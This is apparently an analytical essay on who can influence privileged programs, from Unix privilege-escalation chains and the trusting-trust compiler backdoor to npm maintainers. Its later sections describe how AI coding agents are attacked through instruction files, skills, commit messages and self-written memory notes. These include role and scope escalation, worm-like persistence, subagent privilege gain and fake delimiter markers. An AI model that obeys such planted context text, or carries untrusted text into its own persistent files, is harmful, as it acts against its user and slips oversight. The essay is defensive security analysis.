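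Baldwin gives the output for one MIT machine, where SU-Kuang found a route from ordinary user to root. Every user belonged to a group called MIT, which could write to a startup file of a user Baldwin calls Tom, so anyone could add commands that would run as Tom at his next login. Tom belonged to the Athena Staff group, which had few special powers but could write to a startup file of another user, Dick. Dick belonged to the Staff group, whose members could write in `/etc`. They could delete the password file there and create a new one with a root password of their choosing.

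Tom and Dick had each made one mistake about who could write to a startup file. By itself, Tom's mistake exposed a group of little importance, and Dick's exposed Staff only to the members of Athena Staff. Together, the two mistakes gave everyone root's authority. An administrator who reviewed the two files separately could easily have judged both mistakes minor.

The search is simple because each rule in U-Kuang's model requires only one thing from the attacker. For the same reason, two users working together can't gain anything in the model that neither could gain alone. Rules for other systems may have more than one requirement. On VMS, an operating system from Digital Equipment Corporation, one route to full control requires both the privilege to submit batch jobs and the privilege to set a job's privileges. An ordinary transitive closure can't represent a rule with two requirements, so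 the search has to track combinations.

The writers may also be on other machines. Berkeley Unix let a user list remote computers from which to log in without a password, so an administrator of a listed computer could act as that user. *NetKuang* (Zerkle and Levitt, 1996) extended Baldwin's search to networks and examined many machines in parallel. According to Chari and colleagues, a directory on a shared disk may also look safe from one machine but be unsafe on the machine that stores it.

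### Counting the writers on one server

Suppose a second server has 60 accounts besides root and also runs the backup program as root, but without plug-ins. Root and the technician can edit the settings file, and the four members of the operators' group can write to the directory that holds it. The start script runs `compress` without giving its full path, and nine developers can write to the first directory on the search path. One of the developers is also an operator.

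This person's account, dana, has a startup file that five interns can edit. One of those interns keeps private tools in a directory that comes first on the intern's own search path, and three contractors can write to that directory.

| Step | New writers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions on the settings file | root and the technician | 2 |
| Manipulators of its pathname | 4 operators | 6 |
| Search path for `compress` | 8 developers, since dana already counts | 14 |
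| Closure, round 1 | 5 interns, through dana | 19 |
| Closure, round 2 | 3 contractors, through one intern | 22 |
| Closure, round 3 | nobody | 22 |

Checking only the settings file would have found two writers. The full list also helps an administrator predict the effect of each repair. Closing the search-path directory to developers removes eight people, but the interns and contractors remain because dana is still an operator. Correcting dana's startup file also removes eight. Both repairs together reduce the total to six, and reducing it further requires changing the settings directory.

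### How far back to go

A *compiler* turned the programmers' readable source code into the instructions in the program file, so anyone who could change the compiler at that time could change the program and also counts as a writer of the file. The compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler produced.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how well such a writer can hide. Thompson changed a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so Thompson made a second change: whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built from it would still add the password to the login program.

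This works because a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. Thompson's harmless example is `\v`, the symbol for the vertical tab character. A programmer first writes in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11, then compiles it. The next version of the source can then define `\v` as `\v`, and the number remains only in the compiled program.

Whoever corrupted the compiler is a writer of the login program, even though they may have no account on the machine and checking current permissions would not identify them. Thompson adds that the same attack would have worked through any program that handles other programs, including processor microcode, and that the lower the level, the harder the corruption is to detect.

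Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, confirmed that the problem goes beyond compilers. They tampered with one copy of a tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. That copy was in the small set of ready-made programs from which NixOS, a version of Linux, builds everything else. The change spread to later copies of the tool and through them to 3,790 of the 3,791 command-line programs tested. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip that tool.

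Auditors can check part of this history with the method in Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which starts from the idea that two honest compilers may produce different instructions that behave the same way. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built with itself, the auditor compiles its source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect corresponds to its source code.

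A match makes the source code worth reading but doesn't show that it's harmless. Wheeler argues that an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and that the defender can choose the second one after the attack. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) objects that the method still assumes at least one trusted compiler, so it makes a hidden change less likely without ruling it out. The comparison also misses the attack by Malka and colleagues if the same tampered tool processes both results. Rebuilding a program from the same starting set also fails, because it reproduces the tampering exactly. Some projects therefore shrink the starting set, in one case to a few hundred bytes.

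Comparison is even harder for the hardware beneath the software. Wheeler cites a 2016 demonstration in which University of Michigan researchers sabotaged a processor with a change that a single employee at a chip factory could make. Chip makers often can't check for such changes, even in principle, because the companies that supply parts of the design don't let them see what those parts contain.

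No audit can trace every party this way, and most don't need to. The developers of the compiler and the makers of the processor are writers of nearly every program on the machine, so listing them for each program doesn't help distinguish one from another. It makes more sense to record them once, as parties on whom the whole machine depends, and trace no further. Baldwin stopped at about the same point, assuming that the people and sources that update the system are trustworthy.

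If nine developers can change the company's own build server, which compiles the backup program, they are writers of that program in particular, and the company can do something about their access.

### What the list gets wrong

Any change to permissions, groups or startup files can make the list obsolete. Baldwin found about two new problems a month on machines whose administrators tried to keep them secure. On one undergraduate machine, administrators ran U-Kuang every Friday morning to close holes before the weekend, and eventually discovered that intruders were running it every Thursday evening.

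The list also leaves out former writers. Chari and colleagues describe an attacker who plants a link in a directory that anyone can write to. If an administrator later removes that access, the directory looks safe, but the link remains and programs will follow it.

Kuang also misses whatever its rules leave out, so a short list of writers may only mean that the model is incomplete. SU-Kuang ignored search paths and didn't check command files for the other programs they start. U-Kuang handled both, but it could only print a warning for a privileged program it didn't recognise. Neither version modelled software bugs or password guessing, though Baldwin estimated that an attacker who could read the password file could try 2,000 common passwords against an account in a few minutes.

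The list also includes many people who will never attack anything. Baldwin observes that users often have powers that everyone expects them not to use, and that members of the staff or operators' groups on most Unix sites could make themselves root if they tried. U-Kuang therefore compares its results with a table of who should have each privilege and reports only the differences. This keeps the report short, but it depends on administrators having thought carefully about the table.

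Even a complete list can't show which writers are dishonest or careless. The 22 accounts on the example server may all belong to honest people, but an outsider who steals any one of their passwords can control the backup program.

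## Why an AI agent's context works like a program loader, and where it does not

When a developer launches a coding agent, the harness searches directories, opens the files it finds and builds the model's first input from them. An ordinary program does much the same with its libraries and settings when it starts. Most parts of one have a counterpart in the other:

| Ordinary program | AI agent |
|---|---|
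| Search path | Directories where the harness looks for instruction files and skills |
| Shared library | Skill |
| Settings file | Configuration of the harness and its tools |
| Environment variable | Date, folder listing, recent commit messages |
| The process's permissions | The tools, and the permissions with which the harness runs them |

### Search paths, skills and settings

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts in the working directory and checks every directory above it for a file called CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. A search for a command stops at the first match, but this search continues to the top. The harness puts every file it finds into the context, with the one nearest the working directory last. Let $M(d_i,f)$ be the parties able to create, edit or replace a file called $f$ in directory $d_i$. The writers are then

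$$W=\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} M(d_i,f)$$

The search covers every directory, including those above a match, so one file in a shared folder near the top can affect all the projects beneath it.

Other products use different rules to choose which files to load. Li and colleagues found that Codex skips a project's AGENTS.md if a file called AGENTS.override.md exists beside it. In OpenClaw, a personal agent, a skill found later replaces an earlier one with the same name, so an auditor has to check the directories after the first match. Kimi CLI takes skills from the first directory on its list that exists. An empty directory near the top hides every skill further down, so an attacker can remove useful guidance from the context without writing any text.

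A skill is like a library in that the agent uses it when a task needs it, and it is often written by someone else. The likeness is closest for skills that include scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the harness runs such a script without putting its source code into the context, so the model receives only the output.

OpenClaw stores skills from its public registry in the user's workspace without checking a signature. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) says this design is based on the assumption that the operator put every skill there and that each one reflects the operator's intentions. But people often install skills that someone else wrote.

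Configuration files can control the search. In Codex and Gemini CLI, they can list the directories from which to load skills and memory files, as well as the shell commands the agent may run. Claude Code's settings can also define *hooks*, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before each tool call. Environment variables can also carry text to the model. Aider, another coding agent, copies the user's language setting from one and checks only its length and characters, so the value could contain an instruction in plain language.

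An agent's authority is whatever its tools can do when the harness runs them, and a list of tools can make that authority look smaller than it is. A shell command can create or overwrite a file unless a permission rule, a hook or the user stops it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes an example subagent as unable to write files, even though it has a shell as well as three tools for reading and searching files.

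*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, proposes a trusted computing base for an agent. It consists of the model's weights and system prompt, the software that isolates and runs tools, the secrets store, and the index of private documents the agent can search. The definition doesn't mention instruction files or saved notes. This gap is similar to the one in IBM's definition for AIX, because a project's instruction file makes no security decisions but can still influence an agent that has a shell.

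### Role and scope

Li and colleagues write the content, role and scope of a context source $S_k$ as

$$S_k=(s_k,\rho_k,\sigma_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the content, $\rho_k$ the role and $\sigma_k$ the scope. Scopes have an order, as roles do: $\sigma_{\text{user}}>\sigma_{\text{project}}>\sigma_{\text{session}}$. Text with session scope disappears when the agent stops, text with project scope returns whenever the agent starts in that project, and text with user scope returns in all of the user's projects.

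An attack begins with a source $S_j$ that the attacker controls, such as a web page. The agent copies the attacker's text, or something similar to it, into another source $S_k$. Li and colleagues define two kinds of escalation:

- *Message-role escalation* means that the text gains a higher role, so $\rho_j<\rho_k$.
- *Cross-scope escalation* means that the text gains a wider scope, so $\sigma_j<\sigma_k$.

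If an agent copies a sentence from a project's instruction file into the one in the developer's home directory, the sentence's scope widens from one project to all of them, though its role may stay the same. If the agent copies it into the description of a project skill, and the harness gives skill descriptions the system role, the sentence gains a higher role but still applies only to that project. Copying a sentence from a web page into the project's instruction file raises its role and widens its scope.

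These escalations resemble the upward paths that Biba's theorem rules out, with roles or scopes in place of integrity levels. The match is imperfect because an integrity level reflects how much the owners trust a party, while a role depends on where the harness puts the text. Codex and Claude Code give a project's instruction file the user role, but Cline, Kimi CLI and several others give such a file the system role, even if the same people wrote it.

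A low-trust writer may not need to escalate privileges. The version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues examined put the five latest commit messages in the system role. If a maintainer used it to review an outsider's proposed change, the outsider's commit message was given the highest role before anyone had approved the change. An auditor therefore needs a column for writers as well as columns for role and scope.

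### A write that schedules a read

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, add time to the picture. They study attacks that persist in an agent's files and spread to other agents, and they describe the dangerous pattern as three events in a fixed order:

$$\text{tainted write to } f\ \longrightarrow\ \text{exposed read of } f\ \longrightarrow\ \text{high-risk action}$$

First, a *tainted write* puts text from an untrusted source, or text derived from it, into a file $f$. Later, an *exposed read* places the content of $f$ where it can influence the model or another component that decides actions. The agent then takes a *high-risk action*, one that can preserve, carry out or spread the attacker's influence, such as running a shell command or sending a message to another agent.

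In an *opaque read*, the opposite of an exposed read, a trusted local program reads the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or a yes or no. A format check is opaque if the program reports only "valid", but exposed if it quotes a faulty line, because the line can contain anything. Running the file as a script also counts as an exposed read.

Zha and Wang treat every load into the context as exposed, even if the text changes nothing, because no general procedure can decide whether a piece of text influenced a model's later choices. This avoids missing an attack but marks many harmless sessions as contaminated.

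A tainted write to most files has no effect until a person or an agent chooses to open the file. The harness opens an automatically loaded file at the next launch without anyone choosing to, so writing to it amounts to scheduling an exposed read. The technician's edits to the backup program's settings work the same way. Some personal agents wake at regular intervals to check a file of pending tasks, so the read can follow the write within minutes even if nobody is at the computer.

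The delay makes the attack harder to notice. A filter that examines one exchange at a time may encounter only a harmless-looking note being saved on Monday and a familiar memory file being loaded on Friday. The sequence can also repeat. Zha and Wang's high-risk actions include writing to an automatically loaded file, so one attack can end with the write that begins the next.

### Counting the writers of one agent

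Suppose a developer called Nora uses a coding agent on her company's web application. The agent has a shell and runs with her permissions. The harness loads seven context sources:

| Context source | Role | Scope | Main writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in system prompt | system | user | the vendor |
| Company instruction file | user | user | the IT department |
| Nora's instruction file | user | user | Nora |
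| Project instruction file | user | project | the project team |
| Latest commit messages | system | project | the project team |
| Skill for database changes | user | user | the skill's publisher, through updates |
| Memory file | user | project | Nora |

Nora can also edit the skill, because it is in her home directory, and the IT department can change any file on the machine. Neither is a new party, so the full set of writers has five members: the vendor, the IT department, Nora, the project team and the publisher.

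In this example, the vendor and the IT department have the level High, Nora and her team have Medium, and the publisher, whom nobody at the company has checked, has Low. The agent's ceiling is Low because the ceiling formula takes the minimum. The company should therefore trust this agent, including its shell, no more than it trusts the publisher of one skill.

The possible gains don't follow the same order. Nora gains nothing by editing the files, since the agent can do only what she can. A member of her team could gain access to her private files and other projects. The publisher, which has no account on the machine, could gain everything Nora's account permits. The vendor could gain just as much, but the company has already decided to trust it.

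The table lists only the sources that exist. If the harness searches upwards as Claude Code does, the auditor also has to check every directory above the project. Nora keeps the project in her home directory, where only she and the IT department can add files. If it were in a shared folder where 40 employees could create files, all 40 would belong on the list, because any of them could add an instruction file.

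### The agent as its own writer

Claude Code saves notes on things like build commands and past mistakes in memory files, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main one at the start of each session. Anthropic lists Claude as the writer of these notes, but what Claude writes depends on what it has read.

Suppose Nora's agent looks up an error message and finds a web page that recommends downloading a repair script before running any tests. The agent records the advice in its memory file. A week later, Nora asks for a small change to the login page. The harness loads the memory file, and the agent downloads and runs the script before testing the change. Whoever wrote the web page has never had access to Nora's machine, but influenced what the agent wrote in its memory file and, through that file, a command it ran.

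Under the rule for indirect writers, anyone who can influence a writer belongs in the set. Let $W_0$ be the five parties already found, and let $V$ be everyone whose text reaches the agent through its tools. If the agent can write to any source that a later session loads, the set becomes

$$W^{*}=W_0\cup\{\text{the agent}\}\cup V$$

$V$ includes whoever wrote each web page the agent reads, anyone who comments on those pages, and the developers of any outside package whose files the agent opens. $V$ also grows. If the agent reads 20 pages a day, a memory file could contain traces of 4,000 pages after 200 working days.

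A page's author needs no write access to influence the session in which the agent reads the page, but write access lets that influence outlast the session. Besides the memory file, an agent with a shell and Nora's permissions can change her instruction file, the project's instruction file and the skill, and can add commits with messages it has written. Only the built-in prompt and the company's file are out of reach, assuming root owns both. Most of the agents that Li and colleagues tested could also modify their own configuration files when the user had turned off approval prompts.

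File permissions don't show any of this. The agent runs under Nora's user ID, so the system records its notes as her files. An auditor who checked only permissions would find that only Nora and the administrators can edit the memory file, and might consider it one of the safest files on the list.

A command that the user runs on purpose can also move text between files. Claude Code's `/init` command examines a project and drafts a CLAUDE.md file, drawing on any instruction files for other agents that it finds there. A developer who accepts the draft may be turning text that somebody else wrote for a different tool into instructions for Claude Code.

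Some researchers have designed agents with this problem in mind. In *Trident* (2026), anything an earlier task wrote starts the next task labelled untrusted, so text from a web page can't become trusted by passing through the agent's notes. *ClawMMU* points out that restoring a checkpoint of an agent's state may bring back a memory that somebody has since withdrawn, a problem that older labelling systems didn't face.

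### A subagent with almost no permissions

Nora's team now adds a research subagent. It can search the web and write files in a folder called `notes`, but it has no shell and can't write anywhere else. The main agent, its parent, loads everything in `notes` at the start of each session.

The subagent is granted very little authority. But it can write to its parent's load set, so it could gain any authority the parent has and it lacks, including the shell and nearly everything else that Nora can do. A web page can influence the subagent, the subagent can write a note, and the parent can load the note and run a command, all without any component exceeding its permissions. Zha and Wang demonstrated a similar route in which an agent with few permissions passed text to one that could run shell commands, although the text travelled through a shared messaging channel.

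How much the subagent gains depends on what the parent does with the folder. If the parent only copied the notes to a backup disk without reading them, the subagent would gain little. The parent could also use an opaque read, in which a small program checks that each note contains only a package name and a version number, then returns a fixed code that indicates whether the package is out of date. The subagent could still give a false version number, but it could not add a paragraph of instructions.

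Moving the folder could make matters worse if it let the research subagent write to the project's `.claude/agents` folder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches that folder for subagent definitions and normally picks up a change within seconds. A definition that lists no tools inherits all those available to subagents, and a project definition called `Explore` replaces the built-in subagent of that name, which can't use the file-writing tools. The research subagent could therefore create another subagent with far more authority than its own.

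Claude Code ignores hooks and certain tool connections in a project's subagent definitions until the user has trusted the folder. But this trust applies to the folder, so it also covers any file that somebody adds later.

A subagent without write permission can still influence its parent, because it normally returns a summary to the parent. Reading that summary is an exposed read. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a separate classifier reviews the summary before the parent receives it.

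### Where an agent differs from a loader

When a program calls a library function, the processor executes the function's instructions, whereas a model may ignore an instruction in its context. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as context rather than enforced configuration and says that if two of them conflict, Claude may choose between them arbitrarily. For an agent, therefore, whether an action belongs to $R(w,p)$, the set of actions that a writer can bring about by changing what a process loads, is a matter of probability.

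A low probability offers less protection when the file loads automatically. Suppose a planted note succeeds in 2% of sessions. If the sessions were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 sessions would be

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

Real sessions aren't independent, and a model that rejects a note as suspicious in one session may reject it in every session. But the attacker has to write the note only once, and each new session is another attempt.

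Some items in the load set also take effect whatever the model decides. The harness runs hooks regardless of what the model outputs. A Claude Code skill can contain a shell command in special markers, and Li and colleagues found that once the agent uses the skill, the harness runs the command and puts its output in the context. Such a skill runs code as directly as loading a library does. This can also help a defender, because the harness enforces the permission rules in a settings file even if text in the context has misled the model.

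Agents also lack a clear boundary between loading and ordinary reading. A backup program loads its settings but only copies a user's letters, whereas an agent that opens a letter puts it into the same context as its instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The article warns that language models may never be able to separate the two reliably, as databases can.

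Whether a text functions as data or as an instruction can depend on the user's request. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email in a system whose rules forbid sharing project details with outsiders. The email is information to report when the user asks for a summary, but in a different context it implies an instruction to share the details. An auditor therefore can't classify the email as harmless data without knowing what the user will ask.

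In some harnesses, reading one file automatically loads another. When Claude Code reads a file in a subfolder, it also adds any CLAUDE.md from that subfolder to the context. An agent that opens one source file in a downloaded package may therefore also receive instructions from the package's developer.

An agent's load set is therefore open-ended, and its ceiling is Low whenever it reads anything from the public. Refusing such reads can make the agent much less useful. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) considers agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, which mixes trusted and untrusted content. Treating the whole screen as untrusted would protect the agent's integrity but make it useless.

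Message roles rank the text within the context, but they don't solve the problem, because a model has only learned to favour some roles over others. A kernel blocks a forbidden write every time, however persuasive the file's contents. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) attributes the model's learned preference partly to deliberate training and partly to a pattern in the data, where models usually follow text in the higher roles.

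*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label. A command on a web page can therefore pass for a user's request if it is written like one. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models also did not reliably follow role priorities and responded more to signs of authority or expertise.

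Some harnesses add markers to show where, for example, a skill's description begins and ends. Li and colleagues point out that these markers are plain text, so a skill's publisher can type a false end marker and make the rest of the description look like part of the surrounding instructions.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) separates assigning a priority to a text from respecting that priority, two tasks that the word "role" tends to combine. Ordinary software can reliably assign the priority from the sender's identity or the file's location, but respecting it depends on the model.

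A higher role may not give a text more influence. In Zha and Wang's tests, models complied more often with planted text in the user's part of the prompt than in the system prompt, although they published no figures for this comparison. They suggest that models treat the user's text as a direct request, and that it benefits from coming last. If so, message-role escalation could sometimes make an attack less effective, and an auditor shouldn't use roles to rank the danger from different writers.

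### Whether reading is the greater danger

Zha and Wang conclude that for AI agents, reading can be more dangerous than writing, which they say reverses the traditional view that writing threatens a system's integrity while reading mainly threatens its secrets.

Zha and Wang's account fits everyday practice on Unix, where a root process can read anyone's file and keep all its authority, but it doesn't fit the theory of integrity. Biba's 1977 low-water mark policy lowered a process's integrity level when it read less trusted data, and he made much the same point by comparing indirect sabotage to poisoned food. Zha and Wang don't cite Biba, but their exposed read is also close to what he called observing, which means testing information in a way that can change what the process does next.

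*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Biba's rules directly, so a model that reads untrusted data falls to a lower integrity level and may no longer authorise actions that require a higher one. David C quotes a simpler version of the rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's information keeps only that party's privileges.

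A narrower form of the claim is correct. Every attack through an agent's context needs an exposed read, but an attacker needs to write to a file only to make the influence last beyond a single session. In Zha and Wang's own tests, turning off file writing prevented the attack from persisting, so persistence depended on the write as much as on the read.

The claim also doesn't make write permissions less important to an auditor. An agent has to read its main instruction file to get the guidance it needs, so the practical choice is to restrict who can change that file. Zha and Wang's proposed defence does this by preventing the agent from writing to its core instruction files while it runs.

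## Audits of Unix systems and software packages

The first step in restricting who can change a file is to find out who can change it now. Researchers who checked working Unix systems usually found more writers than the administrators had intended.

### Mistakes that keep coming back

Baldwin ran an early version of U-Kuang, which searches for every privilege each user can obtain, on about 30 computers at MIT. The first run on a machine almost always found a way for any user to become root. Most of the mistakes were simple, such as letting a whole group edit a startup file in a privileged user's home directory. Many administrators were surprised that members of their staff, operator and wheel groups could all become root.

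After a few runs, users learned how privileged programs affect one another, and the simple mistakes disappeared. Baldwin still found two new problems a month across the three machines he checked regularly, and most of these problems gave every user root's authority.

Routine maintenance was one cause of security holes. To update a system table, an administrator would rename the old file, which preserved its date, and then edit a new copy. The copy got default permissions instead of the original file's, and the defaults usually created a hole. Another cause was that root's processes read important tables from several directories, and there were many good reasons to let users write in one of those directories.

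Other holes were chains of mistakes, like the one through Tom's and Dick's accounts. On one machine that its administrators meant to keep secure, anyone could gain operator privileges in three steps. A user Baldwin calls Alice objected to computer security on principle and let everyone write to her home directory. Anyone could therefore act as her and use her membership of the games group, which could write to the directory where Bob kept his programs. Bob had no special privileges, but he belonged to a group that Charles, an operator, had set up for friends. Charles had moved a friend's program into his program directory without changing its permissions, so the whole group could still edit it.

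U-Kuang took about 40 seconds to check a machine with 1,100 users and 30 groups. Baldwin doesn't say how many machines he based "almost always" on, and all of them belonged to one university. He concluded that people make mistakes when they change a complicated configuration, and that the results don't show a flaw in the design of Unix.

*The Cops Security Checker System* (Farmer and Spafford, 1990) describes COPS, a free set of about a dozen checks that includes U-Kuang. Some checks find the files named in the startup scripts and the schedule of automatic jobs, and test whether every user can write to them. These checks cover part of root's load set. They miss a file that a large group, but not every user, can write to, though U-Kuang may catch it.

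Over half of the systems that Farmer and Spafford tested with COPS, or heard about from its users, had problems that could give an attacker root access. The security checker had been available for only a few months, and Farmer and Spafford wrote that they didn't know whether the result would hold for other systems. Administrators who try a new checker and report back may not be typical.

Neither study shows how long holes stayed open. In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche examined one system every day for 13 months, from June 1995 to July 1996. It had about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations sharing a file system. Each day their software built a *privilege graph*, in which each node is a set of privileges and an arrow from X to Y means that somebody with X can obtain Y. They looked for 13 common kinds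 of weakness, such as guessable passwords and badly protected startup files, and did not ask anyone to repair what they found.

Some holes closed within days. In October 1995, one user let everyone write to a file that listed who could log in to that user's account without a password, and the hole closed two days later. But another user's home directory became writable by everyone in June 1995 and stayed that way until March 1996. That same month, several direct attacks on root became possible for every user, and most remained possible until about the start of June.

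One mistake can add many writers at once. On 24 August 1995, a single user gave nearly 600 others a means of attack, which created 3,445 new paths from an ordinary user to the administrators' group. Most of those paths disappeared 16 days later, after another user corrected the group ownership of some startup files.

### Measuring the effort of an attack

Administrators can't investigate every new hole, so Ortalo and colleagues tried to measure how much each one mattered. They gave every arrow in the graph a success rate $\lambda$, chosen so that the attack takes an average effort of $1/\lambda$. Their measure is the mean effort an attacker needs to reach the target, or METF. For an attacker in state $k$, it is

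$$E_k=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_{ki}},\qquad \mathrm{METF}_k=E_k+\sum_i \lambda_{ki}E_k\,\mathrm{METF}_i$$

Here $E_k$ is the average effort before any attack succeeds, and $\lambda_{ki}E_k$ is the probability that the successful attack leads to state $i$. The METF of the target itself is zero.

The result depends heavily on whether the attacker can turn back. Suppose the only route to root has two steps, each with a rate of 0.1. The mean effort is $10+10=20$. A new mistake then opens a second route, with an equally easy first step and a very hard second step whose rate is 0.001. If an attacker who starts down a route never leaves it, the mean effort becomes

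$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.1}+\frac12\cdot 10+\frac12\cdot 1000=510$$

The extra hole appears to make the system about 25 times safer. If the attacker can go back and try the attacks left over from earlier steps, the same formula gives about 19.8. This is slightly less than before, which makes more sense.

The August mistake raised the no-turning-back version of the measure by 108%, as though security had improved. The more sensible version was impossible to compute that day because there were too many paths.

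The success rates were also guesses. Ortalo and colleagues used four levels, each ten times harder than the last, and called the assignments "rather arbitrary". They couldn't test the measure against real break-ins because those were too rare. The measure can therefore show roughly when one system gets better or worse, but it doesn't estimate the chance of an attack. They later extended the monitoring to nearly two years for a journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (1999).

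### Holes in the standard setup

Farmer and Spafford found that computers straight from the vendor often let everyone write to critical files and directories. In one manual, the vendor harshly criticised putting the current directory in the search path, then admitted that the safe path was not the default.

Chari and colleagues checked the default configurations of three later systems, Fedora 11, Ubuntu 9.04 and FreeBSD 7.2. They loaded a small library into every program to intercept requests to open, create, rename or delete files. When a program was about to follow a link that somebody else might have planted, the library reported the request but let it proceed. The tests ran from startup to shutdown and included web browsing, printing and installing software.

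The great majority of programs never triggered a report, but the researchers found seven cases in which a process running as root created or wrote a file in a directory that a less privileged system account could change. For example, when the MySQL database started, it opened a test file as root in a directory owned by the `mysql` account, then continued running under that account. An attacker who took over the running database could replace the test file with a link to a sensitive file, and the next restart would corrupt that file. The printing system and the Tomcat web server had similar problems.

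Each of these attacks requires the attacker to take over a system account or process first, but running a database under its own account is meant to limit the damage from that kind of break-in. The study shows that the attacker could damage a sensitive file, but it does not show that the attacker could choose the file's new contents. The `mysql` account is therefore at least a partial writer of files it has no permission to change.

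The default systems also had unnecessary permissions. On Fedora, a group could write to a directory of the desktop login program, although only one account used the group and that account already owned the directory.

The only production machine in the study, a Debian web server, was much messier. Several people managed different parts of the website with no protection between them, and many directories were open to their shared group. One server is weak evidence, but it fits Baldwin's experience that holes accumulate as people use and maintain a machine.

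Chari and colleagues could observe only what programs did during the tests, and their library missed some kinds of request. They also switched off SELinux and AppArmor because these security systems could have interfered with the measurements, but they might also have blocked some of the attacks.

### The smallest set of trusted writers

SELinux adds a second set of permissions to Linux. It gives every process and file a type, and a central policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of file. In *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003) used the example policy to work out which types of process a Linux system has to trust. The policy had more than 50,000 statements, so they built the analysis around a tool called Gokyo.

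The Gokyo analysis began with 12 trusted process types, including those for the kernel, startup scripts, login programs and administrator. Gokyo then searched for anything that a trusted type could read and an untrusted type could write. Biba's strict integrity policy forbids every such overlap.

The researchers could resolve a conflict by adding the writer to the trusted set, leaving its program off the machine, taking away a permission, or rewriting part of the policy. They could also require the reader to check its input, as in Clark and Wilson's model.

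For example, the program that fetches a machine's network settings could write the file that lists its DNS servers. A trusted type could read that file, so the researchers left the program out of their system. The program that adds user accounts could write to general configuration files that the startup scripts read, and the researchers added this program to the trusted set instead of leaving it out.

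The trusted set grew from 12 types to 30, and the researchers excluded 25 others, including those for a mail server, a print server and Windows file sharing. They still had to confirm that a web server would work without the excluded programs. They estimated that the web server would depend on about half as many types again.

Even then, strict integrity was impossible. Trusted processes have to read network traffic and messages from other programs, and no choice of types makes all of that content trustworthy. Jaeger and colleagues proposed checks for these inputs, but more work was needed to show that they would be adequate. Two other conflicts remained. Trusted processes shared terminals with users' programs, and broad rules gave some trusted processes access to every file.

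The number 30 is hard to compare with a count of people because one type can cover several programs, and the administrator type covers all administrators. The analysis also shows what the policy permitted, whether or not any program used the permission.

### Writers of software packages

Many writers of a program have no account on the machine where it runs. JavaScript developers get much of their code from npm, a public registry with an installation tool of the same name. When somebody installs a package, the tool also fetches the package's dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. Every package has one or more *maintainers*, the accounts allowed to publish new versions.

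Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, counted them, using data up to April 2018 on 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. Let $\mathrm{ITP}(p)$ be the packages that $p$ needs, directly or indirectly, and $M(q)$ the maintainers of package $q$. The maintainers whom a user of $p$ implicitly trusts are

$$\mathrm{ITM}(p)=\bigcup_{q\in\mathrm{ITP}(p)}M(q)$$

On average, installing a package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Most of the trusted code came in indirectly, since a package had an average of only 2.8 direct dependencies in 2018, up from 1.3 in 2011. The trusted maintainers correspond to the writers of the files a process loads.

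These maintainers could give a package an installation script, which would run with all the user's permissions. Once installed, the package's code had the full privileges of the application that loaded it.

The authority was also concentrated. The study found 391 maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 who together could affect more than half of npm's packages. On average, the most popular packages relied on only about 20 maintainers, but 643 of the top 10,000 relied on more than 100.

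The count leaves out people who can change a package's source code but can't publish it, even though a maintainer might publish their change without noticing anything wrong. It may also overstate the immediate risk to projects that use a lock file to fix the exact version of every package, because a maintainer's new release can't enter such a project until somebody updates the file.

The figures of 79 and 39 describe npm in 2018, but *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) still presents them as an established property of npm. Newer studies of npm count packages and leave out maintainers. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) covers 41,516 npm packages and a separate group of projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with data up to September 2023. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects in each of ten programming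 ecosystems. Some of their results are:

| Study | What it covers | Packages brought in |
|---|---|---|
| *Pinning Is Futile* | npm packages | median 11, mean 66, indirect only |
| *Pinning Is Futile* | GitHub projects | median 150, mean 392, indirect only |
| *Pinning Is Futile* | GitHub projects, including development tools | median 848, indirect only |
| Arafat | Popular npm projects, including development tools | mean 84 |
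| Arafat | Popular Java projects | mean 80 |
| Arafat | Popular Python projects | mean 10 |

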